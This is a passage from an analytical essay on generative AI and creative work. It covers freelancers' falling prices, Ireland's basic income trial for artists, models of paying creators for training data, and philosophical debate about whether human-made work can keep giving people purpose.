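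Eleven of the 16 participants thought AI was mainly replacing somebody else. Five said it was replacing people with weaker skills, three said simple tasks, and three said other trades. A web developer, for example, said AI was very bad for graphic designers but websites were still in demand. This belief lets freelancers feel needed as long as they keep improving. Ten participants said AI forced them to change or update their skills.

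Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to avoid becoming replaceable, but competitors and clients use it too, which makes the work look easy and pushes down its price. One participant said freelancers had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but it had collapsed and logos now sold for $1 to $3. At $2 a logo, a designer has to sell two and a half times as many to earn what she did at $5, however fast AI makes her.

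AI can weaken a freelancer's bargaining position without doing the job. When a marketing freelancer asked a client why the offer was so low, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." Whether or not that was true, she had to negotiate with a client who believed it or pretended to.

Clients still need people for what AI leaves unfinished. One developer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck and then look for a fairly senior programmer. The developer also said that junior positions had disappeared. If so, experienced workers may feel needed for now, while beginners lose the simple jobs that would have prepared them for harder ones.

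The interviews don't show how common the bind is. Only three participants described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they earned per job. The man who described the logo rule blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI.

### Whether AI itself lowers motivation

The surveys and interviews cannot establish that working with AI reduces people's motivation or sense of ownership, because the researchers did not assign participants to work with or without it. Mao and Zheng cite earlier research in which translators felt less ownership of their texts, but translators who have AI forced on them often lose pay and control at the same time, which could also explain the feeling.

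Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's game designers felt pride, but there was no group working without AI to compare them with, so we can't tell whether using AI affected that pride.

A better experiment would pay illustrators the same fee to make a picture and randomly assign half of them to use an image generator. The researchers could ask the illustrators whether the picture felt like their own, then leave them alone with drawing materials and see who kept drawing without pay. A third group could choose whether to use the generator, to test whether having the choice matters.

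### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland has tested what happens when artists get a steady income regardless of what they sell. From August 2022 to February 2026, its government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. A control group of about 1,000 received only a small payment for taking part (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*).

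After two years, recipients of the basic income spent an average of 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*. The extra time included 5.3 hours making work and 2.9 hours on research and experiments. The table gives further results for October 2024 from Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025).

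| | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week making work | nearly 24 | 19 |
| Did no arts work in the previous six months | 4% to 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Saw low pay as a barrier to arts work | 16.8% | 34.3% |
| Felt downhearted or depressed | 54% | 75% |

Part of the payment's effect was to prevent a decline, since the control group's hours fell during the trial and more of its members stopped working in the arts. The official estimate of the effect on depression is 15 percentage points, less than the 21-point gap in the table, probably because the evaluation subtracted a difference that existed before the payments began.

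A random draw decided who got the money, so the payment is the most likely cause of these differences. Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, also praise the generous survey fees, which kept nearly everyone in the study. But recipients knew that good results might help extend the scheme, and people in the control group may have been unhappier because they knew they had missed out. Self-reported wellbeing is more vulnerable to both problems than records of income would be.

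Recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 less from other work, and they received €100 less in welfare payments, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. Without the basic income, their total income therefore rose by about €120 a month. However, the yearly totals in the same press release imply that arts income rose by only about €300 a month, and the release doesn't explain the difference. With that lower figure, recipients' total income without the basic income would have fallen slightly.

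Either way, recipients earned little for the additional creative work. Eleven hours a week is about 48 hours a month, so €500 a month is roughly €10.50 an hour and €300 is about €6. Their commission prices didn't change measurably.

The government's claim that society got back €1.39 for every euro also depends heavily on the monetary value given to better psychological wellbeing, which accounts for almost €80 million of the €100 million in benefits. Without that value, the return would be about 28 cents per euro.

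#### Why artists don't simply work less

In a standard economic model, people work for money and would rather have free time, so a guaranteed income should make them work less. The economist David Throsby's "work-preference" model assumes instead that artists want to make art and take other jobs only to pay for it.

Suppose a painter works 40 hours a week and needs €400 a week to live on. She earns €5 an hour from painting and €15 an hour from a café job, so she can afford to paint for 20 hours if she works in the café for the other 20. A payment of €100 a week would let her paint for 30 hours and work in the café for 10, with the same total income.

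A programme that paid artists in New York State $1,000 a month had similar results. Recipients spent about 3.9 more hours a week on arts work and 2.4 fewer on other work than comparable artists who didn't get the payments, according to Good Good Good's *This is what happened when artists received $1K a month*. They were also more satisfied with the quality and impact of their art, according to Washington University in St. Louis, whose researchers studied the programme. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work-Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) cites earlier evidence that artists enjoy their jobs more than other workers do, even after allowing for differences in pay, hours and personality.

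#### Feeling like an artist

The Irish government also commissioned interviews with recipients. *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (Dagg, 2025) reports that the payment made many of them feel "legitimate" as artists. They could turn down unsuitable jobs, learn new techniques and take on projects that might fail. They seemed to see state support as recognition that art was a proper profession, even though they had been chosen by random draw and not for their talent.

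The draw also caused tension. Recipients felt guilty towards artists who had missed out, and many told only friends and family about the money. Most used it to supplement other income, and those who relied mainly on it struggled. In the wider trial, almost 30% of recipients still couldn't afford two or more basic items in October 2024. That was down from over 56% at the start but well above the 15.7% in the general population.

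#### The scheme in December 2026

A successor scheme will pay another 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. More than 10,000 people applied. The government had accepted only 780 of them by mid-October, according to Loughlin's *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* (2026), and only 1,247 by 4 December, when it had still not published its final report on the pilot. Some artists will wait until 2027 for their money, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026), although the government has promised to backdate payments to September.

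The Irish government calls its Basic Income for the Arts programme permanent, but each artist's payment is temporary. Under the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application*, anyone who receives the payment from 2026 to 2029 can't apply again until the round that starts in 2034. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget sets aside €34.4 million for the programme. Paying 2,000 artists costs €33.8 million a year, which leaves almost no money for more places.

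The scheme may also miss some artists whom AI has put out of work. Applicants need three proofs of professional practice, and many accepted kinds, such as contracts, exhibitions and published credits, must date from the last three years. An illustrator whose commissions stopped in 2022 could still qualify by showing that she belongs to a professional body or rents a studio, but she would find it harder than a colleague who still had commissions. Applicants may not use AI to fill in the form or generate their proofs.

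### Paying creators for training data

Many creators want AI companies to pay for the work they use to train their models. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (November 2026) show how creators could lose customers because of such payments and still end up richer. In their model, one platform sells two creators' pictures at a single price and also sells pictures made by an AI trained on those creators' work.

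Suppose 1,000 customers have different tastes. A picture that fits a customer's taste perfectly is worth $6 to that customer if the weaker creator made it and $8 if the stronger one did. Both creators' pictures are worth less to customers with other tastes. AI can match any taste, and its pictures are worth $7 to everyone. Creators receive half of the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker one will leave the platform if she earns less than $400, the cost of keeping her work on sale there. The model gives these results.

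| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Pictures sold by the weaker creator | 200 | 0 |
| Pictures sold by the stronger creator | 400 | 50 |
| AI pictures sold | 400 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $400 | $1,662.50 |
| Stronger creator's income | $800 | $1,850 |

Without payment for data, the platform keeps creators' pictures cheap so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. If it raised the price to $4.50, she would sell 150 pictures, earn $337.50 and leave. The platform would lose her data, which would make its AI worse.

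When the platform pays creators for their data, it splits half of its AI revenue equally between the two. The weaker creator earns enough from her data to stay on the platform without selling anything, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures to $7.50, which is more than any customer would pay for hers, and nearly all customers buy from the AI.

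Customers lose from this change because creators' pictures were a bargain at $4. The platform's earnings also fall, from $4,000 to $3,512.50, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it. If the AI then improved so that its pictures were worth $8, customers would buy only AI pictures, and each creator would earn $2,000 without selling a picture.

The result depends on each creator being able to damage the AI by leaving. That is plausible with two creators but not in the stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied, where 62,000 people supplied images in their sample alone. If one photographer's departure barely affects the library, it has little reason to protect her sales, even if it pays nothing for data. Paying for data might then cause little extra displacement, because AI would already have taken most of her customers.

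The payments could also be much smaller in practice. In the example, two creators share $3,325. If 100 creators shared it, each would get about $33. The model also assumes that the platform's AI can't make money without their work, which gives them more bargaining power than they would have if customers were happy with a general-purpose image generator.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even strong legal rights over training data would leave creators underpaid. An AI company with few competitors can hold down the prices it pays them. Creators' works also resemble each other, so a company that has bought one illustrator's cat pictures has less to learn from another's.

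In Dai and colleagues' model, original artists do worst because the AI company prefers typical examples. Scarcity therefore doesn't bring the same reward in a market for training data as it does for a painting at auction. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators together and pay more to those whose work adds most to society. The intermediary would have to know how much each creator contributes, though, and they concede that their model leaves out this difficulty.

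### What each payment restores

| | Ireland's basic income | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes, for three years, for those who win a place | Yes in the model, but perhaps very little with many creators |
| Recognition | Partly, since recipients feel validated as artists | Not unless the platform credits them |
| Exercise of skill | Yes, through more hours of creative work | Only if they use the money to keep creating, or the AI needs new work |
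| Being needed | Little evidence | By the AI company, but not necessarily by an audience |

Ireland's payment to artists helps them most by giving them time to use their skills. Its effect on recognition could change under the new scheme, which will publish recipients' names. In the pilot, artists could avoid resentment by not telling people they received the money.

It is less clear whether more people want the recipients' work. Recipients completed an average of 3.9 more pieces than the control group over six months, but many told Dagg that their involvement with their communities hadn't changed. The official analysis values the benefit to audiences at €16.9 million over three years, or about €2,800 a year for each recipient, roughly a sixth of what the state paid them.

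An artist paid for training data is needed in a narrower sense, because the company may depend on her pictures while its customers have never heard of her. If she keeps getting paid for old pictures, she doesn't have to draw new ones, though she could use the money to paint whatever she likes, as many Irish recipients did. If the company pays for new pictures, she has a reason to keep drawing, but Dai and colleagues' result suggests that the company would reward typical work more readily than experimental work.

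Some artists would object even to a generous payment. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey stopped using image generators after learning that their developers had taken art without permission. Consent and payment might resolve that objection. Another gave up Adobe's software altogether, fearing that Adobe would train AI on clients' pictures. For an artist who sees AI as a threat to her profession, being needed for training data may feel more like a further loss than a replacement for her audience.

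## Whether human purpose can rest on human-made work

Supplying training data would make people useful to machines, but few artists would want to build a life around it. A more hopeful argument says that people will always want some things from one another, however good AI becomes, and that providing them can give the makers a purpose as well as an income. It has four premises:

1. People will go on preferring some things because a person made them.
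2. This preference creates roles that no machine can fill.
3. Filling such a role gives a person purpose.
4. Enough people can fill one.

If the premises are only partly true, the argument may still work for fewer people, or for a kind of purpose that doesn't pay.

### Whether people will keep preferring human work

People's preference for human-made work is much clearer in what they say than in how much they will spend on it. The experiments in which people bid for stories and games found no clear premium for human-made work, though they could have missed a modest one, and none followed the same buyers for years.

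The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives reasons to expect the preference to fade in some areas and last in others. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he wondered whether people believe human company is better than a chatbot's only because of the generation they grew up in. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, said it mattered to him whether the other party was conscious, Bostrom answered that people might eventually stop asking whether it is.

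Nick Bostrom thinks attachment to a particular person is harder to replace. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he imagines a robot that secretly takes a parent's place and seems identical. Even if nobody ever noticed, he says, people who care about truth in relationships might think something had been lost.

The same reasoning applies much more strongly to a drawing by someone's daughter than to a stock photograph by a stranger. The preference for human-made work therefore seems most likely to last where buyers know the maker, or feel that they do.

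### Wishes that only a person can satisfy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. He compares today's necessities, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Without those necessities, something else would have to give life structure.

One of his answers is that a preference can create a role no machine can fill. If one person wants another to do something personally, and the other cares about that person's wishes, they have a real reason to do it themselves. A grandmother who wants her grandson to draw her birthday card won't get what she wants if he asks AI for one, however pretty it is. Similarly, robots that performed a family's rituals wouldn't be continuing its traditions. Bostrom told Bi that priests, prostitutes and politicians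 might keep their jobs for this reason, even if machines could do everything they do.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how many such wishes there are or whether satisfying them would feel worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls some versions gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber a purpose. The pledge exists only to give the climber something to do, whereas the grandmother wanted a card anyway.

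Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, explain why that difference matters. They imagine a janitor who keeps his job only because the government forbids his employer to use a better machine. He still cleans the building and supports his family, but he knows that others are keeping him busy as a favour. They argue that such a job can't sustain self-esteem for long and may be humiliating. They also consider that readers may prefer novels by people because people wrote them. A novelist would then keep her standing even if AI wrote better, because only a person could supply what those readers want.

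Buyers may have both motives, since Abel and Johnson's participants cited concern for writers' livelihoods as well as the meaning of human writing. A novelist might be glad that readers find her work meaningful but uneasy that they worry about her income. But charity may hurt artists less than Cordasco and Véliz suppose. Ireland's basic income made many artists feel more legitimate. It supported work they had chosen and didn't require anyone to pretend that a machine couldn't do it.

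A preference for human work may also create fewer roles than it seems to. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) describes an imaginary furniture factory where machines build the tables and chairs, and workers carve a design of their own into each piece. An American company, Sticks, Inc., already sells furniture that customers buy for its hand-drawn decoration. But if the factory used to employ 100 carpenters and needs only five carvers, customers can get all the human work they want while 95 people lose their jobs. The five who remain have a role that no machine can fill, but other carvers can still replace them.

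### Valued for skill, or for being human

Danaher and Nyholm offer a way to judge how much a role gives the person who fills it. They argue that achievement is an important part of meaningful work and that its size depends on four things:

- the value of the result;
- how far the person brought it about, and not luck;
- what it cost her in effort, time or training;
- whether she chose to do it.

No single factor settles the matter. Mozart may have composed with less effort than a lesser musician, but his operas are no less of an achievement for that. Nor does making a task harder for no reason make completing it a greater achievement.

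They use this account to explain how automation can create an "achievement gap", in which people keep their jobs but lose much of the achievement in them. They distinguish three ways of working with machines, which the table applies to creative jobs.

| Way of working | Example | What the person can take credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising | A writer plans a comic and AI draws it | The story and the choices, but not the drawing |
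| Maintaining | A translator corrects a machine's draft | Fewer errors, but not most of the wording |
| Following orders | An illustrator redraws a picture that a client generated | The drawing, but not the idea |

Danaher and Nyholm think supervisors keep the most credit, though even they can lose credit when the software surprises them. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, didn't work out its winning moves.

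Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that automation may open some achievement gaps without reducing achievement overall, since new tools also allow new achievements. For example, a writer who can't draw may finish a comic she couldn't have made before. The pride of Conlon and Schwardmann's game designers gives this view some support.

By the same four standards, being human is not an achievement. It takes no effort, nobody chooses it, and everyone else is human too. Willemyns is more optimistic in *At least you're likable*. If human presence becomes the scarce good, as Imas predicts, everyone starts with the advantage, whereas only some people have a talent for calculus. But an advantage that everyone shares gives nobody a particular reason to be proud. In practice, Willemyns expects the rewards to go to people who are charming or good at winning an audience,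 and notes that social skills are roughly as heritable as intelligence.

People can also value an achievement both because a human did it and because it was done well. A cheetah is faster than any sprinter, but only people may enter the Olympic 100 metres, and the crowd admires the fastest of them. The same can be true of handmade goods if buyers insist on a human maker and then care how good she is.

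Prices could show how much buyers value human making and how much they value skill. Suppose a factory sells indistinguishable copies of two potters' bowls for $20 each. A customer will pay $60 for an original by the master potter and $50 for one by the beginner. She is paying $30 extra because a person made the bowl and another $10 because that person was a master. If she would pay only $25 for the beginner's bowl, skill accounts for $35 of the master's $40 premium. The master then has more reason to be proud, but the beginner is worse off. Experiments on AI labels usually compare "human" with "AI" without varying the human's skill, so they can't separate the two premiums.

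A person can also find purpose in being needed, without doing anything especially well. The philosopher Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, argues that work which meets other people's significant needs and wants is good in itself. He doesn't think being the first to discover something is good in itself. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still saved many people.

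This view applies well to a friend who sits beside a hospital bed, because the patient wants that friend and no other. It applies less well to an illustrator who meets a client's need when a generated picture would please the client nearly as much. Being one of many acceptable humans therefore seems a weak basis for purpose compared with doing something well or mattering to somebody in particular.

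### Purpose in work that nobody needs

Some philosophers think people can do without being needed. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. Lederman quotes him as saying, "Work is bad for most people most of the time." Jobs take up people's days and put people under someone else's control. Cordasco and Véliz cite a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged with their jobs. Danaher prefers a future in which people spend their time on games and other pursuits they choose.

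His argument is weakest for artists, who tend to enjoy their work more than other people do. *All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Ethics*, bases its reply on this point. When a machine takes over a task that was only a means to an end, such as washing sheets, people still get the clean sheets and lose nothing they valued. Art, science and philosophy are different because people also value doing them. The paper argues that AI would weaken people's reasons to do such work, which could cause a great loss of skill, and would make the work less meaningful even for those who continued.

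Danaher takes much of his idea of a good life from Bernard Suits, a philosopher who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because that rule makes golf possible. Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978) turns the fable of the ant and the grasshopper into a defence of play. In its utopia, machines provide everything, so anything people still do for its own sake is a game. One man who misses work takes up carpentry, which is a game because he chooses to build houses when he could have one without building it.

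Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose". He points out that the goal must limit the means, since otherwise it would make sense to ask the AI to achieve it. A painter who only wants a picture of the harbour can leave the work to AI, but if her goal is to paint the harbour herself, from life, she has a month's work to do.

Suits saw a difficulty with his own utopia. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who can't bear the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers. Eventually they ban the computers, and everyone comes to believe that carpentry is necessary again.

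Some of today's enthusiasm for human-made art may be like this. Readers who didn't know who had written the poems they read preferred ChatGPT's, so a poet who insists that human poems are always better may be deceiving herself. Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-esteem has value in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. But a buyer isn't mistaken if she knows that two houses are equally good and still wants the one a person built. The carpenter can then take pride in having built what the buyer wanted. Elysian Press, in an essay that draws on Suits, suggests that people might work more to afford handcrafted houses and candles, which would give others a reason to make them. The work would then no longer be only a game, because other people would want what it produces.

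It is unclear whether people whose work nobody wants can find enough purpose in obstacles they choose for themselves. In *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, The Economist doubts that even grand adventures, such as settling a new planet, would feel worthwhile indefinitely. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia might have less purpose but thinks beauty, pleasure and love could make up for it.

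According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people could no longer do if machines did everything better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, finds this answer incomplete because Bostrom neither defends it systematically against rival views nor explains how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure.

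### Chess and Go after machines won

Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for years. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 but kept playing until 2005, when he retired as the world's highest-rated player. Lederman writes that chess has never been more popular, though he gives no figures. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, a total that includes people who signed up once and never returned. The boom shows that millions of people will take up a game in which they have no hope of beating a phone. Computers may still have harmed chess, since the lockdowns of 2020 and a hit television series about a chess prodigy also brought in players.

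The best-known Go player to give up the game, however, was Lee Sedol of South Korea, an 18-time world champion. He lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in March 2016 and announced his retirement in November 2019, saying that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top, because there was an opponent nobody could defeat. He had kept playing for more than three years after the match and was 36, which is late in a top Go player's career, so AI may not have been his only reason, though he clearly attributed his decision to it. Lederman says he would feel the same about philosophy if a machine became better at it than any person.

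Lee and the online beginners were probably looking for different things. A club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her, so a machine that can also beat her changes little. Lee had built his life on being the best. If this is right, superior machines do the most harm to the few people at the very top and to anyone who hopes to join them, while most players lose little. Creative work may be similar. An amateur watercolourist never expected to be the best painter in the world, whereas a celebrated illustrator may have worked for twenty years to do what no one else could.

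Two famous careers and a membership count can't establish this. Better evidence would be the share of Go professionals who retired each year before and after 2016, by age and rank, and the number of children who trained to become professionals. Surveys of current players would miss those who left, just as surveys of working illustrators miss those who no longer work in the field.

Machines can also change a game that bans them. Games depend on uncertainty as well as effort, and better machines can reduce that uncertainty. In a comment under Lederman's essay, Jason Polak complains that computers have made the world chess championship duller because so much now depends on technical preparation. He says this is why some players have turned to a version that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Astral Codex Ten extends the worry to weightlifting. If a genetic test and a perfect training plan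 could predict exactly how much each person would lift, there would be little reason to hold the contest.

### Why illustrators can't simply follow chess players

Polak's other objection matters more for artists. Lederman had pointed out that nobody gave up the high jump when people learned to fly. Polak replied that spectators want to see a person jump, but audiences for art mostly want the finished product.

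He overstates the point, since some buyers care a great deal about who made a picture, but the difference is real. Chess moves matter only as part of a contest between people, so the players and their audience lose nothing if a computer could have found better ones. A translated contract, however, is useful to people who never think about the translator. When a machine can produce an equally good translation, the client has no reason to accept a rule against using the machine.

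| | Chess | Illustration and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to exclude machines? | Both players | The client, who may have no reason to |
| What use is the result to others? | None, apart from watching or studying the game | A picture or text they can use |
| What do most people who do it expect? | Enjoyment and improvement | Professionals expect a living |

An illustrator can make the same agreement with herself and draw without AI. That preserves her skill and perhaps her purpose, but it doesn't bring in clients. She could also draw in front of an audience or enter contests, but as in professional chess, only those whom enough people want to watch would earn money. This would be even harder for a translator, because few people would pay to watch someone translate a manual.

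Chess is good evidence that people can still enjoy and value a difficult activity after machines surpass them, but weak evidence that they can still earn a living from it. Nearly all chess players have always been amateurs, while creative professionals face losing the income they earn from their work.

### Whether status can grow

Many people get their sense of purpose partly from being well regarded by someone. If status is a single ranking, human-made work can't provide much more status overall, because one person can rise only if another falls. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. One of them will be disappointed however rich the world becomes.

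Willemyns argues that people aren't all ranked on a single scale of status. She draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw society as a set of "fields", each with its own rules and rankings. People compete mostly within their own field, as chefs do with other chefs, and the number of fields can grow. The internet let fans of marble racing and people who study flags find others with the same interest. AI could also help new fields form by making it cheap to produce things for tiny audiences.

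But each new field may have its own stars. Willemyns notes that the best reviewer of fountain pens doesn't share their audience with the tenth best. So adding communities does more for recognition than for income.

Suppose 100,000 people each spend $40 a year on pottery, and 1,000 potters compete for that $4 million. If everyone buys from one national market and the ten most famous potters take 70% of the money, the remaining $1.2 million can support at most 30 others at $40,000 each. If the same people instead form 50 separate communities, each with 20 potters and 2,000 buyers, and the leading potter in each takes 70%, she earns $56,000. The remaining $24,000 isn't enough for anyone else to live on.

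| | One market | Fifty communities |
|---|---|---|
| Potters in first place | 1 | 50 |
| Most potters who can make a living | 40 | 50 |
| Potters who can't | 960 | 950 |

There are fifty times as many first places, but only ten more potters make a living. But each of the other 950 now works in a group of 20, where the rest can know her name and notice when her glazes improve. Unlike a high rank, that kind of recognition can go to one potter without being taken from another. A person can also belong to several groups, and be a poor potter in one and a valued singer in another.

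People can't always choose which group to measure themselves against. Lee Sedol could have stayed near the top among human players, but he compared himself with the machine. A potter may likewise find that being the best in her town means little once she has seen better work online. Small communities support purpose only if their members care more about one another's opinions than about a global ranking, which is easier in a choir that meets weekly than on a website that counts followers.

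Many people could be recognised by others who care about the same craft, but far fewer could make a living from it. As Vishnoi writes in *Who Pays for What Remains?*, "Mattering is not the same as being paid for." If musicians, teachers and potters try to support one another financially, the money soon goes to landlords, insurers and online platforms, and somebody has to keep adding more.

### Protecting paid roles and unpaid practice

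The hopeful argument works best for people whose work others want from them in particular, and for those who do something difficult well and have an audience that can recognise the skill. It doesn't hold for most of the people who now sell pictures, music or translations, and it seems even weaker as a plan for everyone AI might put out of work. If labour's share of income falls a long way, most people will need both another source of income and a reason to practise a skill that nobody pays for.

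That favours protecting both paid roles and unpaid practice, but in different ways. Governments can defend paid roles where buyers want work made by a person, for example by helping them check who made it. Forcing companies to employ people where nobody wants a person to do the work is much less promising. The workers would still be paid, but if Cordasco and Véliz are right, the jobs would do little for their self-esteem.

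*All Play and No Work?* favors slowing AI down, and argues that the threat to meaning is at least some reason to do so. Cordasco and Véliz reply that rival countries and companies wouldn't agree to stop, and that a halt would deprive people of AI's benefits, including relief from jobs they hate. Their objections to a complete halt don't rule out a slower pace, which could still give people time to adapt.

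Adapting will be hardest for people in mid-career. Scripter (2026) argues in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that other activities can't make up for every loss of meaning from work, even for people with plenty of other sources of meaning. Lederman compares the grief he expects to feel to the decline of the dialects in an Italian mountain valley, which had separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people who miss that life don't want to go back to it, because they couldn't be sure of a meal then. He expects younger generations to manage well without needed work but doubts that he could. This is a reason to give today's illustrators and translators longer and more generous support than newcomers will need, such as several years of income while they find other work or continue their own.

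Money alone won't preserve creative skills. Vishnoi argues that people learn judgement by trying, failing and accepting correction, and that a cash payment doesn't replace the work where they once did this. Illustrators used to learn on simple commissions and translators on easy texts. If those jobs disappear, beginners will need teachers, places to work and people who take their efforts seriously. Bostrom similarly calls for a "leisure culture" that would teach people to use free time well. Ireland's trial suggests that time is a large part of what artists lack.

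Teaching can support artists while helping other people make art. Suppose a city has $1 million a year to spend on the arts. It could pay 25 illustrators $40,000 each to make pictures for its leaflets, which AI could supply for almost nothing. Or it could offer evening classes and studio space to 2,000 people at $500 each. If $300 of each $500 went to teachers, this would pay for 15 teachers at $40,000 each. The city would employ ten fewer artists, who would need help from elsewhere. But the 15 teachers would have students who want to learn from them, and 2,000 people would learn to make art themselves.
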